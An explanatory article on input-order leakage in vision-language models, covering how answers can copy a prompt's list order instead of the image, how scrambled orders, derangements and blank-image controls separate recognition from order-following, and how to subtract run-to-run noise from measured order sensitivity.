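# Input-order leakage in vision-language models: when answers follow the order of the prompt and not the image

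## What does it mean for an answer to follow the prompt's order?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video frames together with text and produces text. The input text, called the prompt, often contains a list, such as possible labels for an image, candidate captions or descriptions of events. Order leakage occurs when the model's answer appears to report what the image shows but instead follows the order of the items in the prompt. If that order happens to be correct, the answer is marked correct even though the model did not take the order from the image.

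### How a vision-language model reads a prompt

A VLM is built around a language model that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as long lists of numbers. An image has to take the same form before the language model can use it. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A neural network called the vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A smaller network, the connector, converts the results into the format that the language model uses for words. In ZAYA1-VL-8B, a patch measures 14 by 14 pixels and the connector merges each block of two by two patches, so a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 visual tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two-by-two merging. Google's Gemma 3 also turns an image into 256 visual tokens,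 according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Visual tokens and text tokens then form a single sequence, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on everything before it, including the part of the answer that the model has already produced. With *v* for the visual tokens, *x* for the text of the prompt and *y* for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

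$$P(y_0,\dots,y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(y_i \mid v, x, y_0,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

This formula conditions the answer on both the image *v* and the text *x*. It doesn't guarantee that a word about the photograph depends more on *v* than on *x*.

Attention, the operation through which each token takes in information from other tokens, does not account for the order of its inputs on its own. If the inputs are shuffled, the outputs are shuffled in the same way. Designers therefore add position codes so that a language model can tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". But the codes apply to everything in the sequence, whether or not its order means anything. Shapourian and colleagues point out that the patches of a photograph have no natural left-to-right order, yet they too enter one after another. The same applies to answer options. *Set-LLM* (2025) observes that language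 models take sequences, so anyone who wants to give one a set must first put it in some order. Its example is a question about the capital of France with the options Budapest, Paris, Heidelberg and Zurich, listed in an order that has no meaning.

The order of whole blocks, such as the image and the question, matters too. In most language models, a token can draw only on tokens that come before it. Gemma 3 lets image tokens draw on later tokens in the same image, but not on a question that follows the image. If the question comes first, the whole image sits between the question and the start of the answer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) compares these two orders with identical content.

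The person who asks the question often doesn't control the order of the inputs. Systems must put images, questions, candidate answers and retrieved examples into a sequence before the model can run (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026, *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*). In deployed systems, search software, tool schedulers and interfaces fix that order (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026, *Same Evidence, Different Answer*).

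### Four photographs and four captions

Suppose a tester gives a VLM four photographs, of a lighthouse, a bicycle, a teapot and a sleeping dog, followed by four captions numbered 1 to 4. The VLM has to write the number of the caption that matches each photograph, in the order the photographs appear. The tester copies the photographs and captions from a file that lists them in matching pairs, without shuffling either, so caption 1 belongs to the lighthouse, caption 2 to the bicycle, and so on. The correct answer is therefore 1, 2, 3, 4.

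When four captions are listed in the same order as their photographs, a model that ignores the photographs and writes 1, 2, 3, 4 gets all four right. If the tester shuffles the captions at random and the model writes 1, 2, 3, 4 again, it gets one right on average, because each caption has a one-in-four chance of landing in its own photograph's place. If the tester restores the original order and asks for full sentences, the same model might write that the first photograph shows a lighthouse, which would be true and would read as if the model had used the photograph.

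This false success required both a model that tends to copy the order of the list and a prompt with an informative order, meaning one that happens to match the correct answer. Either can occur without the other.

Shuffling the input doesn't change the model's tendency to copy the prompt's order, but it makes most of the copied answers wrong, which anyone who marks them can see. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave a VLM the frames of robot videos in chronological order and asked how complete the task was at each frame. The model tended to return steadily rising numbers regardless of how well the robot performed. These numbers look like good judgement for an expert demonstration, where progress does rise steadily and the frame order is informative, but they are wrong for a failed attempt.

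When the order is informative, a model that recognises the lighthouse, the bicycle, the teapot and the dog writes 1, 2, 3, 4, and so does a model that ignores the photographs. The first model's success owes nothing to the order of the captions, so an informative order is a defect in the test and no evidence against any particular model. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) make the general point about video in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They argue that in ordinary data the answer a shortcut would give usually matches the answer the video supports, so researchers cannot tell what caused a model's successes or failures. Calling an answer order leakage is a claim about what the model would have written if the list had been in another order, and one answer to one list cannot establish that.

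*Burn After Reading* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces TempVS, a benchmark built from picture stories. In one task, similar to the four photographs, the model receives pictures in story order along with shuffled sentences and must choose the right order for the sentences from five options. In a separate grounding test, it must choose the picture that fits a single sentence. If a model orders the sentences correctly but cannot match them to their pictures one by one, it may well have relied on something other than the pictures. The tests don't show what that was. It could be the order of a list, the wording of the sentences or some regularity that the model picked up in training.

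Leakage can also be partial. If the second and third photographs show two similar bicycles, a model might recognise the lighthouse and the dog but fail to tell the bicycles apart, and follow the order of the list for those two alone. It would still score four out of four when the captions are in matching order, and shuffling them would lower its score less than that of a model that copies the order for every photograph. The amount of leakage may therefore depend on how hard the images are, so it is risky to classify models simply as copying or not copying.

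### What order leakage is easily confused with

Order sensitivity is the broader notion, covering any change of answer when the items are reordered without changing their meaning, whatever the direction of the change. Paruchuri and colleagues measured it in 18 models in May 2026 by presenting the same material in six orders and counting the items on which the answer changed at least once. They reordered five kinds of material, from answer options to sets of images, and the average share of changed items ranged from 24 to 50 percent depending on the kind. The best model still changed its answer on 13.4 percent of items. These figures show that order affects answers, but not how many of the changed answers followed the order of the prompt.

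Whether a model that copies the prompt's order is also order-sensitive depends on what counts as its answer. A model that writes 1, 2, 3, 4 after every shuffle is stable if the answer is the numbers themselves, but its answer changes with every new arrangement if the answer is the captions they stand for. Paruchuri and colleagues score option lists by content for this reason, and under that scoring a model that copies order is always order-sensitive. An order-sensitive model does not necessarily copy order, because its answers can change with the arrangement without reproducing any order.

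Position bias is a preference for items in a particular place in the prompt, such as the first or the last. In the matching task, a strong preference for the first place would produce the answer 1, 1, 1, 1, which gets exactly one photograph right whatever the order of the captions. Copying the prompt's order produces 1, 2, 3, 4, which can get anywhere from none to all of the photographs right, depending on the order of the captions. Position bias can also produce false successes if a test always prints the right label first.

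A case from Cheng and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell these effects apart in a single answer. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available model, which cartoon character appears on a clock. The right answer, Mickey Mouse, was second among the four options in both versions of the prompt, and only the other three changed places. The model's answer changed from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny. This is order sensitivity that a move of the correct option cannot explain. Position bias is still possible, because Bugs Bunny may have moved to a position that the model favours. The answer does not show order leakage of the kind in the four-photograph example, because it names one character and reproduces no sequence.

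Being misled by a false statement is yet another kind of failure. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) paired images of odd scenes with sentences describing the ordinary scene one would expect. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 26.3 percent of the questions correctly from the image alone and 7.9 percent when the false sentence was added. There, the model was given a false claim about the image. In the matching task, every caption is true of one of the photographs, and the prompt doesn't include any claim about which, so a model that copies the order of the list is treating that order as evidence when it wasn't presented as such.

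The distinction is less clear when the items are events. In some of the false claims used by Sethuraman and colleagues, a self-described expert reports the events of a video in the wrong order. A model that agrees has accepted a false statement that happens to be about order. In ordinary storytelling, two consecutive sentences also usually suggest that the first event came first. Song and colleagues rely on this convention in some of their statements, which consist of two event sentences with no "before" or "after", and the model must judge from the pictures whether the implied sequence is true. Reading such a pair as a claim about time is correct, but it would be a mistake to read a bare list of candidate events that way.

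A text prior is the answer a model favours from wording and world knowledge alone, before any visual evidence. Recipes supply the standard example. Food is cut, then cooked, then served, and a model can produce that sequence without a video. Sethuraman and colleagues tested for such answers with cooking videos whose segments they had rearranged, so that a video might show cutting, then serving, then cooking. If the prompt for that video listed the steps as "serve, cut, cook", the three possible sources of an answer would come apart:

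| Answer | Source that it points to |
|---|---|
| cut, serve, cook | the video |
| cut, cook, serve | a text prior |
| serve, cut, cook | the order of the list |

Their prompts, however, list sequences in an order that already implies the usual answer. A model that gives this answer may have used its knowledge of cooking or copied the list, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. The four photographs avoid this problem because nothing about lighthouses and teapots suggests which should come first.

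Finally, an answer may follow an order in the prompt because the user asked for it. *Gaze Heads* (2026) tested a model that was told to describe six panels in a stated order, such as 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5. The model followed all 720 possible orders perfectly. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found a weaker effect when a model had to list what it saw in photographs. A request to list things from left to right reversed 21.0 percent of the pairs in the original list, compared with 4.3 percent for a sentence that allowed any order. In these cases the user is choosing how the answer is presented, and the order doesn't determine whether each description is true. In the matching task, the order is itself the answer, because writing 2 in the first position means that the second caption belongs to the first photograph.

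Some questions refer to an image by its position, such as "the second image", so a changed answer may be correct when the images are reordered. Paruchuri and colleagues excluded these questions from their summary of image reordering, which removed 52 of the 70 items in one dataset.

### The names in the literature

"Order leakage" is not a standard term, and a search for it will miss most of the relevant research. Cheng and colleagues use "permutation bias" and "permutation sensitivity" for any inconsistency in answers when the input is reordered. Other work uses "order sensitivity" or "position bias", sometimes loosely. Sethuraman and colleagues use "language-only shortcuts", which covers text priors as well as copied order. In *VidHal*, Choong, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) asked models to rank three captions by how well they fit a video, and defined the "regurgitation rate" as the share of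 videos for which a model gives its most frequent ordering. A high rate shows that the answer hardly depends on the video, but not that the repeated ordering matches the prompt's, since a model that always answered C, B, A would score just as high.

Older work uses "order sensitivity" in the opposite sense, as a strength. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) found that image-text matching models such as CLIP lacked it. The models showed little or no preference for a correct caption over the same words in a scrambled order.

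Some researchers guard against the problem without naming it. *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models* (2026) uses a video model to decide which of two actions began first, and the model's instructions include a rule against inferring the order from the candidates' names or the order in which they are displayed. *RoboReason* (2026) trains models to sort shuffled images from robot tasks, and its prompt includes a warning that the numbers on the images do not reflect chronology. These warnings show that the researchers thought the risk worth addressing, but not how often a model would have followed the displayed order without them.

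## How does scrambling the prompt separate recognition from order-following?

A tester can measure how often a model follows the displayed order by reordering the list without changing the images, then checking whether the answers stay with the content or with the positions in the list.

### The procedure

The photographs of the lighthouse, the bicycle, the teapot and the sleeping dog stay in the same order, but the captions now read dog, lighthouse, bicycle, teapot, numbered 1 to 4. A model that recognises all four photographs writes 2, 3, 4, 1. A model that copies the order of the list writes 1, 2, 3, 4, as it did before.

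The tester translates each number back into its caption, so that 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes dog, lighthouse, bicycle, teapot, and then scores the result twice. Agreement with the truth is the share of photographs given the correct caption. Agreement with the list is the share given the caption in the same position, such as the third caption for the third photograph. The model that recognises the photographs scores 100 percent on the first measure and 0 on the second, and the copying model scores the reverse. In the original order, both models score 100 percent on both measures.

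Studies of reordering often use measures other than agreement with the list order. Cheng and colleagues report accuracy in the original order, average accuracy across reorderings, the share of items a model gets right in every order, and the share of answers that never change, right or wrong. A model that copies the list order cannot be right in every order, because the caption in a given place keeps changing. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence of recognition, since a model may pick the same wrong caption each time. Because none of the four measures counts agreement with the list, they can show that order affects the answers but not that the answers follow it.

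After shuffling, the new image labels must not reveal the original order. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs series of brain-scan slices from 90 patients. They removed the original file information, renumbered the slices in each arrangement, and kept a table outside the prompt that matched the new numbers to the original slices. It also helps to draw the shuffled orders in advance, as Paruchuri and colleagues did. They used the same orders for all 18 of their models so that no model got an easier shuffle than another.

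### What the scores imply

Suppose a model treats each photograph in one of three ways. It recognises a share *g* of them, picks the caption at the same position in the list for a share *c*, and guesses at random among the *n* captions for the remaining share *r*, so that *g* + *c* + *r* = 1. The model captions the photographs it recognises correctly whatever the order of the prompt, and each guess has a 1/*n* chance of being right.

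Only the copied answers depend on the order. They are always right in the canonical order, the one in which a benchmark normally presents its items, if that order matches the answers. After a random shuffle, they are right once in *n* times. After a derangement, a reordering in which no item keeps its original place, copying is never right. The three accuracies are therefore

$$A_{\text{canonical}} = g + c + \frac{r}{n}, \qquad A_{\text{shuffle}} = g + \frac{c + r}{n}, \qquad A_{\text{derangement}} = g + \frac{r}{n}$$

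Subtracting the last from the first leaves exactly *c*. A random shuffle lowers accuracy by less, namely *c*(1 − 1/*n*), because some captions fall back into their own places. With four captions and shares of *g* = 0.5, *c* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.2, the two scores come out as follows:

| Order of the captions | Agreement with the truth | Agreement with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0.85 | 0.85 |
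| Random shuffle | 0.625 | 0.475 |
| Derangement | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The drop in accuracy from 0.85 to 0.55 equals the copied share, *c* = 0.3. A wrong answer in the canonical order must be a failed guess, so the guessed share is *r* = (1 − 0.85) × 4/3 = 0.2. The remaining share is *g* = 0.5. As a check, agreement with the list after a derangement should equal *c* + *r*/*n* = 0.35.

The share *g* can overstate recognition because it counts every answer that stays correct wherever its caption moves, including any that come from a text prior. Scrambling separates answers that copy the prompt's order from answers that track content, but other controls are needed to show whether that content came from the image.

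Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Order Matters*, ran a test of this kind on Chinese memes made of several panels. They reordered images and not text, but the arithmetic is the same. A model saw the panels and had to give their reading order, and an answer counted as right only if the whole sequence worked. The table shows accuracy on about 250 memes without accompanying comments:

| Model | Panels in correct order | Panels shuffled | Difference |
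|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.8% | 4.8% | 88.0 points |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 97.2% | 10.4% | 86.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7% | 23.5% | 62.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 51.2% | 41.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 73.0% | 17.5 points |

Li and colleagues also tested the strategy of repeating the displayed order, which scored 0.0 percent on the full set of 868 shuffled memes. Their shuffle therefore worked like a derangement, and the last column estimates *c*. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking scored highest with the panels in the correct order but lost almost all of its accuracy when they were shuffled.

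InternVL3.5-8B is the clearest case. It scored 6.1 percent on the full shuffled set, about a third of the 19.4 percent that randomly chosen orders scored, so something was steering its answers away from the correct order. Copying the displayed order explains both this and its 92.8 percent on unshuffled panels. A count of how often its answers matched the displayed order would settle whether it was copying, but the published scores don't include one.

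### Where the arithmetic can fail

There is good reason to doubt the derivation's assumption that the three shares stay the same when the order changes. Memes are easier to understand with their panels in the right order, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from a loss of recognition. Order can affect which answers a model gets right even when a list has no natural order. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, an early permutation study from 2023, includes a text question that a language model answered correctly until two of the wrong options changed places.

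*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured how often this happens on questions with 20 options. It separated three candidates from the options to which a model gave almost no probability when judging them one at a time. Moving only the candidates changed 14.0 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers and 7.2 percent of Gemma 4 12B's. Moving only the options with almost no probability changed 15.3 percent and 6.0 percent, respectively. Because the candidates kept their positions and letters when only those options moved, a preference for a position or a letter cannot explain the resulting changes.

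In the four-photograph example, suppose that the deranged list confuses the model enough to lower *g* from 0.5 to 0.4, and that the model guesses in the cases it has lost. Accuracy after the derangement is then 0.475, and the subtraction gives a copied share of 0.375, although the true share is still 0.3. The tester can detect this error by checking agreement with the list, which would be 0.375 + 0.05 = 0.425 if the shares were constant but is actually 0.375. A tester who records only accuracy would miss the error and attribute the whole drop to copying. Copying may also vary, for example if a model relies on the list only while the resulting matches look plausible.

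The derivation also assumes that guesses are independent, but a matching task usually forbids using a caption twice. A model that guesses every answer still gets an average of one photograph in four right. Its guesses become more accurate once it recognises some of the photographs. If it recognises the lighthouse and the dog, only two captions remain, so its guesses are right half the time. If it recognises three photographs, only one caption remains for the fourth.

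The same rule interferes with copying. With the captions in the order dog, lighthouse, bicycle, teapot, a model that recognises the lighthouse in the first photograph writes 2. If it doesn't recognise the bicycle in the second photograph, it can't copy the second caption's number, because 2 is already taken. The tester can avoid both problems by allowing repeats or, like Li and colleagues, by scoring whole sequences and estimating chance for whole sequences too.

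### Shuffles, reversals and derangements

Only 9 of the 24 possible orders of four captions are derangements, which move every caption, so a random shuffle usually leaves some copied answers right. With two options, half of all shuffles change nothing. Random shuffles are still useful because they don't limit the test to one arrangement, but the tester has to multiply the drop in accuracy by *n*/(*n* − 1) to recover *c*.

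Reversal needs only one extra run. With an even number of items, it moves every item (a derangement), so copying the prompt order gets none right. With an odd number, the middle item stays in place, so copying still gets one item in *n* right (a third with three labels), which is also the expected accuracy after a random shuffle. Reversal also keeps neighbouring items together. Khoramfar and colleagues used it on brain scans for this reason, since a random shuffle breaks the continuity between adjacent slices and makes the task harder for reasons unrelated to copying.

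A derangement, an order in which no caption is in its own place, separates recognition from order-following most cleanly, but it can also make guessing easier. Anyone who knows that the list is deranged can rule out one caption per photograph, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/4 to 1/3 when there are four captions. With two captions, only the correct one is left. A model that sees a single test prompt cannot know that the list is deranged, but a model trained on deranged lists, or shown several solved examples, could learn it.

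A tester who can run each item *n* times can rotate its list of *n* captions one step at a time, from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 3, 4, 1 and so on. Each caption then occupies each place exactly once, which is called a Latin square. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) uses a Latin square of four orders for questions with four options. Copying the prompt order is right in exactly one of the four runs, so its average accuracy is the same as expected from random shuffling, but without the random variation.

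That luck can be misleading. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes a system for choosing among listed options. One version never changed its answers when the options moved, yet its accuracy differed by 7 points between the best and worst positions of the correct option. The difference must have come from which questions happened to have their correct option in which position. If each question's correct option had appeared in every position equally often, the difference would have been zero.

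### The origin of the method in survey research

People answering surveys may also favour the first or last answer on a list, so researchers vary the order between respondents to keep any one answer from always having the favoured place. This practice is called counterbalancing. Order effects in people are often modest. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) found only small effects of question order in a Facebook survey with randomly ordered questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gave survey questions to language models and flipped the response scale in half the samples. The average answers under the two orders differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the models favouring options listed later.

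Unlike a human respondent, a model can answer the same question in every order without remembering its earlier answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested every possible order of the answer choices for questions with up to six choices (720 orders for six), and at most 5,000 orders for questions with more. For models available only through OpenAI's paid service, it tested up to 50 orders per question.

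Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, used these survey techniques to check language models that label texts for social scientists. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model classified 816 abstracts of biomedical papers, each as an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then reassigned the categories to different letters, moved whole answer lines up or down the list, and reversed the question to ask what was not the paper's main contribution. The smallest model changed between 10.5 and 25.4 percent of its labels, depending on the change to the prompt. The largest changed more than 5 percent on average. The study used no images, so it is a source for the method but not evidence about whether VLMs use the image.

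A stable answer can still be wrong. Experts had classified 62 of the papers as interesting hypotheses. In several conditions, the labels that changed for these papers ended up more accurate than the labels that stayed the same, by as much as 55 points. One likely reason is that 79 percent of all the papers were new findings. A model that defaults to the most common label will give stable answers, but they will be wrong for the rarer kinds of paper.

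### Controls for rival explanations

Even a clear tendency to answer 1, 2, 3, 4 can have several causes. Each of the following controls changes one part of the prompt to remove one of them:

| Control | Rival explanation that it removes |
|---|---|
| Blank or grey image | Something in the images produced the answers |
| Mismatched image | The images' match to the text produced the answers |
| One option at a time | The order of the options affected the choice between them |
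| New letters, contents in place | The model favours certain letters or counts upwards |
| Instruction and answer format reordered separately | Only one of the two places in the prompt is responsible |

When four grey rectangles replace the photographs, the images give no reason to prefer any caption. If the model still writes 1, 2, 3, 4, that order comes from the text or layout of the prompt. Zhang (2026) used this control in *Where the Image Sits*, a study of seven openly available VLMs. He kept the options in a fixed order and moved the image from before the text to after it, which changed 41.0 percent of the answers on average. The study tested the position of the image rather than the order of a list, but its controls also apply to lists.

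Zhang's grey images also show how often a model can answer correctly from a text prior alone. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs with three or four options each, Qwen3-VL-4B got 86.0 percent right with the real images and 47.3 percent with grey ones. Chance would give between 25 and 33 percent. On such a test, some of the answers that survive scrambling would also survive the loss of the photograph. *Modality Fault Lines* gave its models only the four options, without the image or the question, and they got 30.0 percent right, compared with 25 percent by chance.

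EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, lists the same ten options with every image, so replacing the images with grey makes all 300 prompts identical. Moving the grey image changed either all of a model's answers or none, but each of these figures amounts to a single observation. Results also depend on the kind of blank image. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked VLMs to rate how concrete a word's meaning is on a five-point scale. InternVL3's typical error was 1.00 points with a white image and 1.70 with random visual noise, so neither can simply stand for the absence of an image.

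Jiang and colleagues shuffled the photographs among their words, so that each word appeared with a real photograph of another item. They kept everything else the same, including the set of photographs. Matching photographs raised the ratings compared with these mismatched ones. Mismatched photographs mostly increased the errors relative to a white image or no image, but the errors had no consistent direction. The control therefore separated the disturbance that any photograph causes from the upward effect of a matching one.

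In the matching task, the tester would show four photographs that fit none of the captions. No answer would be correct, so the tester could measure only agreement with the list. A derangement is useful here too, because it guarantees that no item gets its own image back. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) used one when training a model that completes programs for computer-aided design. Each program received another program's header, which broke the pairing but left the headers and their frequencies unchanged.

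Showing one option at a time removes the list. The tester asks separately whether each caption fits the photograph and records how strongly the model favours "yes". If a model matches the photographs correctly this way but fails with a scrambled list, it could recognise them and the list caused the failure. Zhang found that moving the image still changed 42.3 percent of answers when the options were shown singly, so the order of the options could not have caused that effect. The method needs one run per option, and it replaces a comparison with a series of yes-or-no judgements, which may have biases of their own.

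It can also identify guesses. For an abstract about health-care priorities in Oregon, Li asked the smallest Llama model about each of the three categories separately. The model's probabilities for "yes", scaled to sum to one, were 0.326, 0.337 and 0.337. Its choice among the three would have been close to random, and such cases belong in the guessed share *r*.

Letters and numbers create a problem of their own, because an option has a content, a label and a position, and most reorderings move two of these together:

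| What the tester moves | What stays tied together | What the test separates |
|---|---|---|
| Contents, under fixed letters | Letter and position | Content from the other two |
| Contents with their letters | Content and letter | Position from the other two |
| Letters, over fixed contents | Content and position | Letter from the other two |

A model that writes 1, 2, 3, 4 may be following the list or counting. If the tester labels the four captions K, C, R and F, a model that follows the list writes K, C, R, F, which counting would not produce. When Zhang swapped the letters and left the contents in place, 15.5 percent of answers changed with the image first and 39.3 percent with the image last, so the models reacted to the letters. But moving the image changed about 41 percent of answers with either lettering, so on average the letters did not account for the effect of moving the image.

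Finally, a prompt often contains the same list twice, once in the instruction and once in the format for the answer. A tester who shuffles the captions but forgets the answer template leaves the informative order in the prompt. Khoramfar and colleagues reversed two tumour diagnoses in each place separately and in both together, and recorded how many patients received a different diagnosis. On one of their two types of scan, the results were:

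| Model | Both reversed | Instruction only | Answer format only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 8.9% |

Neither place accounts for the whole effect, and the two effects are not additive. With 90 patients, the gap between 11.1 and 14.4 percent is only three patients. Gaps this small need a same-order control, in which the tester repeats an identical prompt to see how often answers change by chance. These percentages also don't show whether the new diagnoses moved towards the label listed first, so they measure order sensitivity and not order leakage.

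### When a new order makes a new question

Scrambling works only if the items mean the same thing in any order. "None of the above" stops making sense if it moves to the top of a list, and "both A and C" becomes a different claim when different options are labeled A and C. The tester has to rewrite such options, keep them in place or leave those questions out. Otherwise, sensible answers will count as errors when they are mapped back to the original content.

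The answers on a rating scale run in order from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", so shuffling them randomly would produce a scale that no questionnaire uses. Reversing them keeps the scale in sequence. *Stance Drift* (2026) used reversal to check a study of how AI-mediated communication distorts people's messages, and its summary measure was 0.584 with the reversed scale and 0.570 with the original. This suggests that the overall result didn't depend on the direction of the scale, although individual answers could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out.

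To test whether a model can find the right order, the tester needs to know which orders are right. Li and colleagues had annotators judge whether rearranging each meme's panels would ruin the joke or make it incomprehensible. They judged that it would for 868 of 1,214 memes, and only those went into the ordering test. Some of these memes still have more than one valid order, for example when the two middle panels can be swapped, so Li and colleagues accepted every order that kept the joke intact.

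## How much of a changed answer is due to order and not chance?

A model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. If a tester shuffles the captions and the answer changes, the tester can't attribute the change to caption order without knowing how often answers change when the prompt stays the same.

### Why an identical prompt can get a different answer

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token and its answer shouldn't vary. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a test in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts.

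Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on which numbers they add first. With three digits, for example, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250, and the remaining 3.4 is lost. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects how it divides up the sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. The difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but once one token changes, everything after it can change too. In the test that *GYROval* cites, all 1,000 texts became identical once the calculations no longer depended on the batch size.

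Long answers give these differences more chances to change the result. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked each of four models 100 text questions four times at temperature 0. When Llama-3.1-8B answered with a letter alone, it gave the same answer all four times on 90 questions. When it reasoned before answering, that number fell to 73. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 99 to 79, and for GPT-4.1 mini only from 100 to 96. The tester therefore has to measure the noise for each model and each answer format.

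Sometimes reordering has no visible effect beyond the noise. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines tests on which a smaller VLM beats a larger one. To check that the order of the options wasn't responsible, the study repeated six of these comparisons in a total of 17 runs, 11 with reordered options and six with the original order on different computers. The smaller model stayed ahead in every run, and its lead varied about as much when the order changed as when only the computer changed. Without the six runs in the original order, that variation would have looked like an effect of reordering.

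### Facet-Probe

The six-order test of 18 models by Paruchuri and colleagues, called Facet-Probe, is the broadest measurement of order sensitivity in VLMs. It covers six proprietary models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and 12 openly available ones, with 12 datasets and more than 400,000 trials. The results for the five kinds of reordered material were:

| Reordered material | Changed items, average of 18 models | Changed items, Gemini-Pro 3.1 |
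|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 11% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% | 13% |
| Ranked documents from a search | 26% | 8% |
| Sets of images | 24% | 10% |
| Mixed sequences of text and images | 50% | 25% |

Gemini-Pro 3.1 has the lowest average across the five kinds, 13.4 percent.

For each item, Paruchuri and colleagues drew the six orders at random, without repeats where at least six orders exist. With *N* items and *y*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub> for the answer to item *i* in order *k*, the flip rate is

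$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,6} \text{ are not all equal}\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A flip rate of 36 percent therefore means that the answer to 36 percent of the items *can* change, and the chance that any particular reshuffle changes an answer is lower.

Options and short phrases are easy to compare, but many of the answers for mixed text and images are whole paragraphs whose wording almost always differs between runs, so another language model judged whether the six paragraphs meant the same thing. On questions with short, definite answers, this judge's flip rate was 4.8 to 11.1 points higher than a direct count of answers that switched between right and wrong. Some of that gap is expected, because the direct count misses changes from one wrong answer to another. But the 50 percent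 for mixed material depends partly on the judge and isn't strictly comparable with the other figures.

The figure for sets of images should be read with caution because 18 questions carry half its weight. It averages two datasets equally, Mantis-Eval and a set of questions about medical images called MedFrameQA, and leaves out questions that refer to an image by its position. This removes 52 of the 70 questions in Mantis-Eval but only 5 of the 200 in MedFrameQA, so each remaining Mantis-Eval question counts almost 11 times as much as one from MedFrameQA. Paruchuri and colleagues base their conclusions about image order on MedFrameQA.

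### Subtracting the noise

To find out how many of these flips would have happened anyway, Paruchuri and colleagues ran a same-order control. They gave the model each item six times in its canonical order, counted flips by the same rule, and subtracted:

$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = F_{\text{reordered}} - F_{\text{same order}}$$

They did this at temperature 0 for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and the cheaper Gemini-Flash 3. MedXpertQA, in the table below, consists of medical exam questions with retrieved text passages.

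| Dataset and model | Same order | Reordered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA, Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| MedFrameQA, Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| MedXpertQA, Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| MedXpertQA, Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

Reordering raised the flip rate in every case, but on the medical images Gemini-Flash 3 changed 10 percent of its answers even without reordering. Reordering added 4 points, or about eight of the 195 questions. On MMLU-Pro, a text-only test with reordered answer options, between 51 and 75 percent of the flip rate remained after subtracting the flips that occurred without reordering.

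The control has to use as many runs as the reordered test, because chance alone produces more flips when there are more runs. Suppose each question has two plausible answers and the model gives the less likely one with probability *q* on each run, whatever the order. The probability that *K* runs don't all agree is

$$1 - (1-q)^K - q^K$$

With *q* = 0.02, this comes to 3.9 percent for two runs, 11.4 percent for six and 18.3 percent for ten. A tester who compared six shuffles with two identical runs would attribute 7.5 percentage points of noise to the order.

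The difference also does not identify which individual flips the order caused. A question whose answer changes in both tests adds nothing to the difference, even if reordering alone would have changed the answer. This matters most at higher temperatures, where answers vary more by chance. When the options were reordered, the difference for Gemini-Flash 3 fell from 4.9 points at temperature 0 to an average of 2.2 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. The swing in accuracy between orders, corrected for noise, fell proportionally much less, from 17.3 to 14.1 points. The order was still affecting the answers, but the added noise hid much of its effect on the flip rate.

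The noise on two Gemini models is also a poor guide to the noise on the other 16. Paruchuri and colleagues asked six proprietary models the same question three times in each order. The three answers disagreed in 6.3 percent of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 31.0 percent for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. Taking the majority of the three answers changed the flip rates by no more than 4 percentage points, which suggests noise did not cause most of the flips in these models. There was no matching check at temperature 0 for the 12 openly available models.

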